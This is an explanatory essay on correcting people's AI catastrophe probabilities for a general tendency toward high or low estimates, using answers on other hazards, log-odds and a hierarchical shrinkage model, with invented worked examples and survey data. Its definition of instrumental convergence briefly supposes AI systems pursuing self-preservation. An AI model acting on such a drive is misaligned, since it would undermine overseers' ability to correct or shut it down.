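# Using estimates for unrelated hazards to adjust AI catastrophe figures for disposition

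## What does it mean to adjust an AI catastrophe figure for disposition?

An AI catastrophe figure is the probability a person gives for artificial intelligence causing a disaster for humanity as a whole, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Writers on AI often call it p(doom). The figures vary widely, even among AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 of the 5 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Adjusting such a figure for disposition means estimating how much of it comes from a person's habit of giving high or low numbers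 for bad outcomes of any kind, and removing that amount. The estimate is based on the same person's answers about other hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics or nuclear war.

Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Omar, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. Catastrophe here means more than 10% of humans dying within five years. This definition comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which experts and generalist forecasters estimated risks to humanity.

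| Catastrophe by 2100 (invented figures) | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 15% | 2% |
| Engineered pandemic | 12% | 1% |
| Asteroid or supervolcano | 1% | 0.01% |

Ruth and Omar both give 10% for AI, but their answers in the other rows make it hard to treat the two forecasts as interchangeable. Omar's other answers would not lead a reader to expect a figure that high, so something specific to AI has probably raised his estimate. Ruth may have the same reasons, or she may give figures of this size for any disaster she is asked about. Her 10% is therefore weaker evidence than Omar's that the case for AI risk is good. It could still be accurate, since the world may be as dangerous as she thinks.

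### The parts of a stated figure

Most readers of an AI catastrophe figure want the part that comes from evidence and argument about AI. Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests that people's exposure to the arguments is uneven. Of those who answered, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. This could be because the arguments persuade the people who meet them, but it could equally be because people already inclined to worry seek the arguments out. Field did not measure temperament, so the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

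General beliefs about the world also affect a person's figure for AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks that governments respond badly to new threats, or that civilisation is fragile, will give higher figures for AI and for most other hazards. Such a view is still a belief, held for reasons that others could dispute.

Disposition is a person's tendency to give high or low figures for bad outcomes of any kind, regardless of their evidence or beliefs about the hazards. Two people could agree on every fact and argument and still give figures of 2% and 8% for AI catastrophe, because one of them feels danger more readily or is more willing to put a large number on a vague fear.

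The rest is noise, which is whatever would have been different on another day or another form. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues gave each AI researcher they surveyed one of three similar questions about extinction: one about AI advances in general, one about human inability to control AI, and one about the next 100 years only. Format can matter far more than wording. Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), which presents the results of the 2022 tournament, discuss a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the extinction estimates by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, and guessed that it would be smaller among the tournament's participants. An effect like this pushes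 everyone who fills in the same form in the same direction, so it distorts absolute figures more than comparisons between people.

### Log-odds and control hazards

Adjustments for disposition use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability, because nearly all the differences among low answers are negligible in percentage points. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that, leaving out zeros, the 95th percentile answer was between 66,500 and 489,000 times the 5th percentile answer, depending on the category of participant or hazard.

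| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

Each row is 2.2 to 2.4 units above the previous one, so going from 0.1% to 1% is about as large a step as going from 1% to 10%. Adding one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 whatever the starting probability, and no adjustment can push a probability below 0% or above 100%. The scale cannot represent an answer of exactly 0%, which some people give, because 0% has no finite log-odds.

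On this scale the parts of a figure add up:

*stated log-odds for AI = case about AI + general beliefs + disposition + noise*

This simplification is useful because it shows the difficulty. A single answer gives one equation with four unknowns, so we cannot work out from Ruth's 10% alone how much each unknown contributes.

A control hazard is a hazard other than AI whose estimate is used to measure disposition, and the question about it is a control question. Ruth's answer on asteroids reflects her beliefs about asteroids, her general beliefs, her disposition and some noise of its own, but it should not reflect the case about AI. Averaging over several control hazards and comparing her with other people who answered the same questions reduce the noise and the quirks of any one hazard. Her general beliefs and her disposition still cannot be separated, because each shifts all her answers in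 the same direction, and most disputes about the method start from this problem.

### Why not use a track record?

We can usually correct a forecaster by comparing their past predictions with what happened. If someone gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on fifteen of them, their probabilities are too high and a listener can adjust them down. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened. Survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence, favouring a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 20% by a factor of only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24.

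Nobody can calibrate forecasters directly on the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking their accuracy on intermediate milestones instead. It treats extending track-record methods to long horizons as an open problem. Some short-range forecasts from the 2022 tournament have now been scored. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute counts 38 questions out of 172 with known outcomes. Its full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the experts and the superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions) had performed about equally well overall.

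Scores like these come from short-range questions, so they may miss the tendency that needs correcting if it appears only on distant ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. Forecasts about control hazards can cover the same distant dates as the AI question, and they can be compared without waiting for an outcome. The comparison can show that Ruth's numbers run higher than other people's, but not whose numbers are closer to the truth.

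### Temperament as a prior

The suggestion that personality explains some of the disagreement comes mainly from a comment on the tournament. The Effective Altruism Forum user ramekin proposed that high or low neuroticism (a proneness to anxiety and other negative emotion) maps onto "a strong global prior that the world is/isn't dangerous". A prior is the probability a person starts from before looking at the particular evidence. In a later comment, ramekin added that a question about extinction by 2100 is so abstract that people have little to go on except their sense of whether bizarre and horrible things are common or rare. Questions about 2030 give people more to go on. Since personality changes slowly, its influence would also explain why months of debate changed so few people's views.

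ramekin offered the explanation from temperament as a conjecture and proposed testing it by giving every participant a standard personality questionnaire. Karger and colleagues explain the same stubbornness without temperament. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely as the risk of an embarrassing score falls. ramekin also gave equal or greater weight to openness, a readiness to entertain strange ideas. Openness might raise a person's figure for AI, a strange hazard, without changing their figure for nuclear war, a familiar one. In that case, using familiar hazards as controls would not detect the effect of openness.

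A study of the US public weakly supports the neuroticism half. Guingrich and Graziano, in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, found that less neurotic people tended to view AI more favourably. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* reports that the measures included the Ten Item Personality Inventory, which has only two questions for each trait. A correlation between a two-question score and attitudes to AI does not establish a general tendency in the probabilities people give, or how much to subtract from anyone's figure.

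### What the adjustment is for

People may want an adjusted figure to compare two forecasters, explain why two camps disagree, or correct a whole group's headline number, and these uses have different requirements.

Comparing forecasters is the least demanding use of the adjustment, because any tendency they share to give high or low figures cancels out. If Ruth's control answers put her disposition 1.5 log-odds units above the group's average, removing it lowers her AI figure from 10% to 2.4%. Lena, a third invented forecaster, gives 1% for AI and low figures for everything else, and her disposition is 1.5 units below the average. The correction applies to optimists too, so her AI figure rises from 1% to 4.3%. Lena therefore turns out to be more worried than Ruth about AI in particular, although her original figure was a tenth of Ruth's.

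Explaining a disagreement between forecasters means dividing the gap between their figures among its causes. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. According to its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics 0.12%, a gap of 5.3 log-odds units. One of the best questions they found would close only about 1 of the 20 percentage points, so disposition could explain much of the gap. If the concerned group's answers on control hazards had run 2 log-odds units higher than the sceptics' (an invented number), a general tendency could account for a little over a third of it.

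However, one result from the same project counts against giving disposition too large a share. When asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, population collapse and very low well-being, the concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%, a gap of less than half a unit. A fixed tendency that shifted every answer about bad outcomes by several units should have produced a larger gap.

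A group's headline number is the hardest figure to adjust. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises 1,321 AI researchers' answers to the general version of the survey question that Grace and colleagues used. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The high answers pull the mean far above the median, and if many of them come from people who give high answers to everything, the mean partly reflects who happened to respond. But measuring each person against the group cannot remove a tilt that the whole group shares. Suppose a group's two members say 1% and 50%, and the entire difference is disposition. Adjustment moves both to 9.1%, which lowers the mean from 25.5% to 9.1% but leaves the average in log-odds unchanged. Shifting that average requires a standard from outside the group,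 and the researchers' survey had no control hazards in any case. This limit matters in practice because headline numbers get repeated. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, got a median of 10%, and thinks it likely that their answers echo published expert polls, among other things in their training data.

No published study appears to have adjusted anyone's AI catastrophe figure using the same person's answers on other hazards. The nearest precedent concerns biology. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, used a tournament question about natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, to help decide whose forecasts of engineered pandemics to trust. The third of respondents most concerned about AI gave such a catastrophe a 0.14% chance by 2100, while the least concerned third gave it 0.01%. Clancy took this as a sign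 of general pessimism or optimism, and as one of three reasons to prefer the superforecasters' figures to the experts'. He did not compute a correction for either group.

He places the fault with the pessimists because gloomy people are more likely to study catastrophe, and because superforecasters find out when their optimism proves wrong. Both reasons are plausible. But that feedback comes from short-range questions, and it has not always kept superforecasters from guessing low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2021–2023 experiment in which they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than any other group, and continued to do so in the second year. Underestimating progress is a different mistake from underestimating danger, but the result is a reason to measure the low answers as carefully as the high ones before deciding which to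 correct.

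## Do the same people give high figures for every hazard?

To a large extent they do. The best evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. A little over half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or general existential risk. When it announced the results, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that risk estimates were "highly correlated across topics". People who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for biological risks and nuclear war. Without a correlation like this, we couldn't use a person's answer on nuclear war to adjust their answer on AI for disposition. But the correlation could have causes other than disposition, and the announcement doesn't give its coefficient.

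### How the tournament worked

The tournament suits the question because everyone had to answer for every hazard. Participants gave probabilities of extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 from AI, nuclear war, biological agents and other causes, using definitions that took the organisers about six months to write. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the procedure in a podcast interview (*#200*, Rodriguez and Harris 2024). Participants first made their forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation, but few changed their minds.

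The organisers could easily pay for accuracy on the shorter-run questions. They set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn most by stating the probabilities they really hold. Nobody can collect a bonus on extinction by 2100, so participants gave their own forecasts on the long-run questions without payment for accuracy. They also predicted what superforecasters and experts would answer, which the organisers could score. Teammates voted on the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The published analysis relies mainly on the unpaid forecasts, so participants lost no money if their answers to the questions that matter most here were careless or reflected their temperament.

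The participants were unusual. About 500 people applied, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger mentioned three superforecasters who declined to join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and he suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the problem. If people who would have given very low or very high estimates for every hazard did not take part, the correlation among the participants is weaker than it would be in a more complete sample.

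### How far apart the forecasters are

Forecasters differed much more than one would guess from the headline medians. In the tournament's public data, 88 superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The 29 AI experts' answers were closer together and, apart from two outliers, ran fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The answers of the 15 general experts on existential risk differed by only a factor of about 10 to 100.

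Most superforecasters put the probability of nuclear extinction within a few orders of magnitude of 1 in 1,000, but one put it at 1 in a trillion. Their answers on natural hazards were less spread out than their answers on AI. The lowest non-zero answers in the tournament, converted from the annual rates in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, were about 1 in 100 billion for AI, 1 in a trillion for nuclear war, and 1 in 700 million for natural hazards. Answers on natural hazards may vary less because people can start from the record of past asteroid impacts and eruptions.

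The spread of answers gives a rough sense of how much disposition could account for. On the log-odds scale, the 5th and 95th percentile answers are about 11 to 13 units apart. If the answers follow a bell curve on this scale, their standard deviation is between 3.4 and 4 units, so a forecaster one standard deviation above the average gives odds 30 to 55 times the average forecaster's. The disposition of 1.5 units invented for Ruth is less than half a standard deviation.

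The extra spread on AI also counts against a purely dispositional explanation. If people differed only by a fixed amount that each person added to the log-odds of every answer, the spread in log-odds would be the same for every hazard. The spread may be wider on AI because forecasters disagree about AI in particular, or because disposition has more influence where the evidence is thinner.

### How strong is the correlation?

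The square of the correlation coefficient gives the share of the variation in AI answers that answers about another hazard can predict. If AI and nuclear answers correlate at 0.8, the nuclear answers predict 64% of the variation in the AI answers. At 0.3 they predict only 9%, so an adjustment based on them could achieve very little.

A coefficient also depends heavily on the scale and on a few extreme answers, as five invented forecasters can show.

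| Invented forecaster | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% |

The correlation between the AI and nuclear war figures is above 0.99 in percentages, almost entirely because of the fifth forecaster, and 0.51 in log-odds. Without the fifth forecaster, the log-odds correlation is −0.52, meaning that the people who gave higher figures for AI tended to give lower ones for nuclear war. Whether an analyst would call these answers "highly correlated" therefore depends on which scale they use and whether they include the fifth forecaster.

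Zeros cause the opposite problem, because they hardly matter in percentages but can dominate in log-odds. In the tournament, 7 of 163 people gave exactly 0% for AI extinction, 10 of 161 for nuclear extinction and 9 of 159 for extinction from natural hazards. To keep these people, an analyst has to replace the zeros with some small number. Suppose that 4 people in 100 answer 0% to both the AI and the nuclear question, and the analyst enters one in a quadrillion each time. Suppose also that the other 96 people's answers to the two questions are unrelated, with an average of −6 and a standard deviation of 3.5 log-odds units. The correlation across all 100 people is then about 0.73, entirely because of the four who answered zero. Dropping the zeros avoids this but also discards some of the most optimistic people. Correlating ranks instead of values is a better solution, since a zero then counts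 only as the lowest answer.

Mixing experts with superforecasters could also create a correlation, if one group gave higher answers than the other on both hazards, but this effect is probably small. Suppose the experts' answers average 2 units higher than the superforecasters' on both AI and nuclear war, which is about the gap between the groups' medians on AI extinction. If the groups were the same size, the standard deviation within each was 3.5 units, and the answers were otherwise unrelated, the overall correlation would be only 0.08. A high correlation on the log-odds scale would therefore have to come mostly from differences between individuals within the groups.

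In Clancy's comparison, the thirds of the group most and least concerned about AI were 2.6 log-odds units apart on natural catastrophes, which gives a rough sense of the size of these differences. The figure cannot replace a coefficient because it compares only the two ends of the group, but it is hard to explain by a particular view of machine learning.

One result seems to count against a general tendency to give high figures. Karger had thought that the experts might be more worried than the superforecasters about everything, but both groups put extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%. The experts' higher figures for AI therefore do not come from a tendency to give higher figures than the superforecasters for every hazard. Individuals within each group can still have such a tendency. If both groups contain some people who give high figures for everything and others who give low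 ones, the groups' medians for natural extinction can be the same even though people who give higher figures for it also tend to give higher figures for AI.

### People who predict others well

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues for measuring this skill on the grounds that feedback on long-range forecasts arrives too slowly to be useful.

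Some evidence suggests that asking people to predict the answers of a well-chosen group encourages good forecasts. In an earlier experiment that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, three groups of 500 members of the public answered short-run questions. One group received no payment for accuracy, another earned money for being close to the truth, and the third earned money for being close to the superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group.

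People who give low figures can be better at predicting other people's answers without being more perceptive. People often assume that others think as they do, and in a group where most answers are low, this assumption is more accurate for those whose own answers are low. Suppose the median answer is 0.4%. Someone who believes 0.5% and expects everyone to agree will be wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, while someone who believes 20% and makes the same assumption will be wrong by almost 20 points. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts, as we would expect if they assumed that others agreed with them. The Forecasting Research Institute later found no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk. The result on predicting others is better evidence that low answers go together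 across hazards than that low answers are right.

### A general factor of doom

A month after the tournament ended, and before its results were public, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts proposed a mechanism that would produce such a correlation. *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger 2022) starts with a survey of climate experts in which those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Heninger had expected the most worried experts to be the most willing to consider it. He guessed that people first decide how bad the situation feels and then answer each specific question to match. Someone who feels that climate change is hopeless would then say that the damage will be severe, current policies will fail, and geoengineering will go wrong.

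Policy preferences could also explain the survey result, without any general factor of doom. An expert who wants governments to cut emissions may think geoengineering would weaken the pressure to do so, and may oppose it more strongly the more urgent the cuts seem.

Heninger proposed testing his idea with questions that all sound alarming but are not obviously connected. His climate examples included how much one degree of warming would weaken the Asian monsoon, how many people a 50-centimetre rise in sea level would displace, and how much carbon dioxide the United States would emit in 2040. If the same people gave gloomy answers to all of them, he would take it as evidence that they were relying on a general feeling instead of a detailed model.

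He suspected that AI safety researchers did something similar, and listed nine questions on which their views seemed to be correlated. These included how soon human-level AI would arrive, how suddenly it would improve afterwards, how hard it would be to give it good values and how hard it would be to enforce rules on its developers. He had no data on safety researchers, so he checked three pairs of answers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The first pair compared the chance of extinction from losing control of AI with the chance of human-level AI within ten years. The second compared the chance that AI would become vastly smarter than humans within two years of reaching their level with the chance that it would reach that level within 20 years. The third compared the chance of a tenfold acceleration in technological progress with the date by which human-level AI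 had a 50% chance of arriving.

Heninger saw no correlation in any of the three pairs he chose. This is weak evidence against a general factor, because he looked at so few pairs and judged them by eye. He also could not tell whether the researchers had several detailed models in mind or no model at all. Random answers to unfamiliar questions would look just as uncorrelated as careful ones.

Some of these answers ought to correlate, so a correlation between them is not necessarily a bias. If human-level AI arrives soon, people have less time to prepare for it, and if it then improves suddenly, they have less time to correct mistakes. Both should raise the probability of catastrophe. A person might also believe that current researchers will stumble into powerful AI with little warning, and that one belief would support an early arrival, a sudden improvement and a high risk. It would explain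 less well why the same person thinks governments cannot coordinate even when they have time. A broader belief that machines and institutions are both hard to steer would explain that too, but not a high figure for supervolcanoes.

Questions about other hazards are a better test of temperament than more questions about AI. Heninger's nine questions all concern AI, so a consistent theory of AI could explain why a person's answers to them are related, even if temperament played no part. That theory would be much less relevant to an estimate of asteroid risk. Heninger himself suggested finding out whether "doominess in one field" goes with doominess in others, and the tournament had in effect already collected the answers.

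### Can mood move estimates of unrelated risks?

Experiments on mood have shown that estimates of unrelated risks can rise and fall together for reasons other than evidence. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people a short newspaper report of a tragic event and then asked them to estimate how often various causes of death and other misfortunes occurred. These readers gave higher estimates for a wide range of risks than people who had not read such a report. Johnson and Tversky had expected the largest increases for risks similar to the one in the story, but similarity made no difference. A report of a happy event lowered the estimates by a comparable amount. Reading about one person's unrelated death teaches people nothing about how often floods occur, so information about the hazards can't explain these changes.

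Later experiments complicated the idea of one general effect. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner's *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001) found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk while angry people gave optimistic ones, although both emotions are unpleasant. This held for habitual fear and anger, which are closer to disposition, as well as for emotions induced in the experiments. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (2000), by David DeSteno and colleagues, found that sadness made people judge saddening events more likely, and anger did the same for infuriating ones. If emotions work this way, a control hazard will measure the relevant tendency only if it arouses roughly the same feeling as AI does.

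A passing mood is unlikely to explain much of the tournament's correlation. Participants worked on their forecasts over about four months, and one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Good and bad days should partly average out, unless people copied their early answers forward. The experiments are more useful for showing that estimates for different hazards can shift together without any new evidence. A lasting tendency to feel fear could cause the same kind of shift throughout the tournament.

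### What could be behind the correlation

People may give high figures for every hazard because of their temperament or because of how they use numbers. Two people may both think that extinction from a hazard is possible but extremely unlikely, yet one may write 0.1% and the other one in a billion. Their answers are 13.8 log-odds units apart, although they hardly disagree. Someone who rarely writes anything below 0.1% will give high answers for every remote hazard without being gloomy. Karger believes that most people do not really know how to think about probabilities as small as one in a million, since few events in an ordinary day are so rare.

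General beliefs about the world would also lead the same people to give high figures for every hazard. Karger thinks participants differ in how fragile they believe the world is, and that this affects their answers on nuclear war, pandemics and AI alike. Participants may also have seen a cause shared by several hazards. Someone who expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build, for example, has a reason to give higher figures for both AI and biological catastrophe.

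Some answers may be correlated because they came from the same book. Karger recalled experts saying they based their forecasts on Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the existential risk over a century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Anyone who copies both figures will be well above the superforecasters on both hazards. They will have adopted Ord's general beliefs, and possibly his disposition, but may not share his temperament.

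The correlation cannot separate these explanations, because it measures only the total variation that the answers share. Suppose that AI and nuclear answers both have a standard deviation of 3.5 log-odds units, which is a variance of 12.25, and that they correlate at 0.5. The shared variance is then about 6.1. If shared causes and copied sources play no part, and general beliefs are unrelated to disposition, the variances from disposition and belief must add up to 6.1. Any split between the two, including all disposition or all belief, would give the same correlation. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he thought it was impossible to distinguish excessive pessimism or optimism from a view that the world's risks are connected. He is right when there is only one round of answers about several hazards. Ruth's 10% for AI should be lowered by the full amount that her other answers suggest if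 the shared variance is all disposition, and left unchanged if it is all belief.

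## How does a hierarchical model estimate and remove a forecaster's general tendency?

A hierarchical model estimates how far a person's answers tend to run above or below the rest of the group's, which nobody can judge just by looking at the percentages. An analyst can then subtract that amount from the person's AI figure. The model is hierarchical because it estimates each person's tendency together with the spread of tendencies across the group. The estimate does not show whether the tendency comes from temperament or from general beliefs.

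### The parts of the model

The model describes each answer as a sum:

*log-odds answer = typical level for the hazard + loading × the person's intercept + the person's specific view + noise*

The typical level is the panel's central estimate for the hazard. Everyone gives low figures for asteroids, so one person's low figure means little until we compare it with other people's. The typical level should be the average in log-odds or the median, because a few high answers can dominate the ordinary mean. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Vasco Grilo's tabulation of the 2022 tournament data, the mean nonzero answer for extinction from natural hazards is 0.0084% a year, and the median is about 130 times lower. If an analyst used that mean as the typical level, the median forecaster would look almost 5 log-odds units more optimistic than typical.

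Each person has one intercept, which represents the tendency the analyst wants to remove. Someone with an intercept of 1 gives odds about 2.7 times the panel's on a typical question. The loading for each hazard sets how strongly the tendency affects answers about that hazard. If every loading is 1, a person's intercept shifts all their answers equally.

The specific view is what the person thinks about one particular hazard, such as that astronomers have already found most of the dangerous asteroids. The adjustment should keep this part of the AI answer. With only one answer per question, the model cannot separate the specific view from noise, so an adjusted AI figure still contains the noise in the original answer. Asking the AI question again a few weeks later would give some idea of how large that noise is.

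### A worked example

Marta and Felix are two more invented forecasters on an invented panel. A person's excess is the log-odds of their answer minus the log-odds of the panel's typical answer.

| Catastrophe by 2100 (invented figures) | Panel | Marta | Marta's excess | Felix | Felix's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 20% | +1.56 | 1% | −1.65 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 3% | +1.12 | 0.2% | −1.62 |
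| Natural pandemic | 0.3% | 1% | +1.21 | 0.1% | −1.10 |
| Asteroid | 0.003% | 0.01% | +1.20 | 0.001% | −1.10 |

Marta's average excess on the three control hazards is 1.18 units. The model subtracts only part of this excess from her AI answer, because an average of three answers is a rough guide to a lasting tendency. Under assumptions explained below, it subtracts three quarters, or 0.88 units, which lowers her figure from 20% to about 9.4%. Subtracting all of it would lower her figure to 7.1%.

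Felix's average excess is −1.27, and three quarters of that is −0.95. Subtracting −0.95 raises his AI figure from 1% to 2.6%. Without shrinkage, it would have risen to 3.5%. Marta's original figure was 20 times Felix's, and her adjusted figure is a little under 4 times his. They still disagree about AI, but much of the original gap also appears in their answers about nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids.

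Neither calculation uses the panel's 5% for AI, which serves only as a reference point for interpreting the results. After adjustment, Marta is still 0.67 units above the panel on AI and Felix 0.70 below it.

### Why leave out the AI answer?

Marta's AI answer is also higher than the panel's, but the analyst leaves it out when estimating her intercept. Otherwise, the analyst would treat her opinion about AI as evidence of a general tendency, then use that evidence to lower her AI estimate.

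Suppose a third forecaster also says 20% for AI but gives exactly the panel's figures for the three control hazards. Those answers give no evidence of a general tendency, so the intercept is zero and the AI figure stays at 20%. If the analyst had counted AI as a fourth control, the average excess would have been 0.39 and the adjusted figure 15.5%. The adjustment would have cut the figure by almost a quarter only because the forecaster disagreed with the panel about AI.

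People with a high disposition give higher AI figures on average, so the AI answer contains some information about the intercept. Using that information properly requires knowing how much people's specific views on AI vary. If they vary a lot, as the wide spread of AI answers suggests they may, leaving the AI answer out of the intercept estimate reduces precision only slightly. Leaving it out also makes the correction easier to defend to the person whose figure it changes.

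### How much to shrink

Anyone with a high average on three questions probably has a high intercept, but specific views and noise that happened to point the same way have probably also raised that average. On a new set of hazards, the same person's average excess would usually be closer to zero, so shrinkage moves the estimated intercept toward zero in advance.

The right amount depends on two variances. The first, τ², measures how much intercepts differ between people. The other, σ², measures how much a single control answer varies around what the intercept would predict, because of specific views and noise. An average over k control answers reduces that second variance to σ²/k. If the loadings are all 1 and everything follows a bell curve, the best estimate of the intercept is the average excess multiplied by

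*weight = kτ² / (kτ² + σ²)*

Marta has three controls, so with τ² and σ² both equal to 1, the weight is 3/4. With one control it would be 1/2, and with ten it would be 10/11. Under this formula, each added control raises the weight, but the gains soon become small.

An analyst would estimate the two variances from the panel's answers. If the controls all vary by the same amount, the correlation between any two of them equals τ²/(τ² + σ²), so the analyst can calculate the weight from that correlation.

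| Correlation between controls | Weight with three controls | Marta's adjusted AI figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 15.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 11.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 9.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 7.8% |

Without the tournament's coefficient, it is unclear which row is closest to the real panel.

Even if the variances are right, 9.4% is only a central estimate. Marta's intercept has a standard error of 0.5 in this example, which gives a 95% range of 3.7% to 22% for her adjusted figure. That range includes her original 20%. Three control questions are enough to show that Marta probably tends to give high estimates, but too few to measure that tendency precisely.

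The formula also assumes that, apart from the intercept, a person's answers on different controls are unrelated, which may not be true. Someone who distrusts governments might give high figures for both nuclear war and pandemics but an ordinary one for asteroids. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, works out how much a decision maker gains by consulting several experts whose errors are correlated. The same arithmetic applies to controls. If the leftover parts of k answers correlate at ρ, they are equivalent to only k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent answers. At a correlation of 0.5, Marta's three controls are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, so the weight falls to 0.6 and her adjusted figure rises to 11%. Even with many more controls correlated at 0.5, the equivalent number would never exceed 2.

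Shrinkage in log-odds is a standard technique, and people who build AI forecasting systems use it too. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment that pulls a system's repeated forecasts on a question towards a crowd estimate or a historical base rate. The intercept model uses nearly the same statistics, but it pulls a person's estimated *tendency* towards zero instead of moving the forecast itself towards the crowd. A person whose answers on every control are well measured and ordinary can therefore keep an AI figure far from the crowd's.

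### What if the tendency affects AI more than other hazards?

Disposition may influence AI answers more than asteroid answers, because forecasters have a much thinner record to go on for AI. AI would then have a loading above 1 in the model. With a loading of 1.5, the analyst would subtract 1.5 times Marta's estimated intercept, and her figure would fall from 20% to 6.2%. With a loading of 0.5 it would fall to 13.8%, and with a loading of zero it would not change. The choice of loading therefore matters at least as much as shrinkage.

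An analyst can estimate loadings from how answers vary together across the panel. Suppose the covariance between AI and pandemic answers is 1.5, and the covariance between nuclear and pandemic answers is 1. If the intercept is the only thing connecting the hazards, the loading for AI must be 1.5 times the loading for nuclear war. The data don't determine the overall scale, because doubling every loading and halving every intercept gives the same predictions. Analysts usually set one loading to 1 and measure the others against it. Anything else that connects AI with pandemics, such as a shared cause, will distort the estimate.

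The spread of answers is only weak evidence about loadings. In Grilo's table, the 95th percentile answer on nuclear extinction is about 5,800 times the 5th, a gap of 8.7 log-odds units, while the gap for AI is about 13. (The nuclear ratio is well below the range of 66,500 to 489,000 that the text of the same post gives for all its categories.) The AI gap could be wider because the AI loading is about 1.5 times the nuclear one, which would justify a larger correction. It could also be wider because people disagree more about AI in particular, in which case more of each person's AI figure is worth keeping.

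### Correcting the spread without correcting the level

Subtracting intercepts brings forecasters' estimates closer together, but we can't use it to determine whether the whole panel is too pessimistic. Each intercept measures a forecaster's tendency relative to the panel's average, so the intercepts average zero. When everyone has answered the same control questions, the corrections cancel out and the panel's average log-odds for AI stays the same.

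The panel's mean probability can still fall sharply, because the adjustment usually lowers a high answer by more percentage points than it raises a low one. This happened in the earlier example of two people who said 1% and 50%.

In Grilo's table of the tournament data, the mean answer for AI extinction, leaving out zeros, is 0.120% a year, while the average in log-odds corresponds to 0.00548%. If disposition explained the whole spread in answers, full adjustment would move everyone to the lower figure and cut the mean by a factor of 22. A newspaper could then report that experts were far less worried than they had seemed, when the analyst had only reduced how much the highest answers counted.

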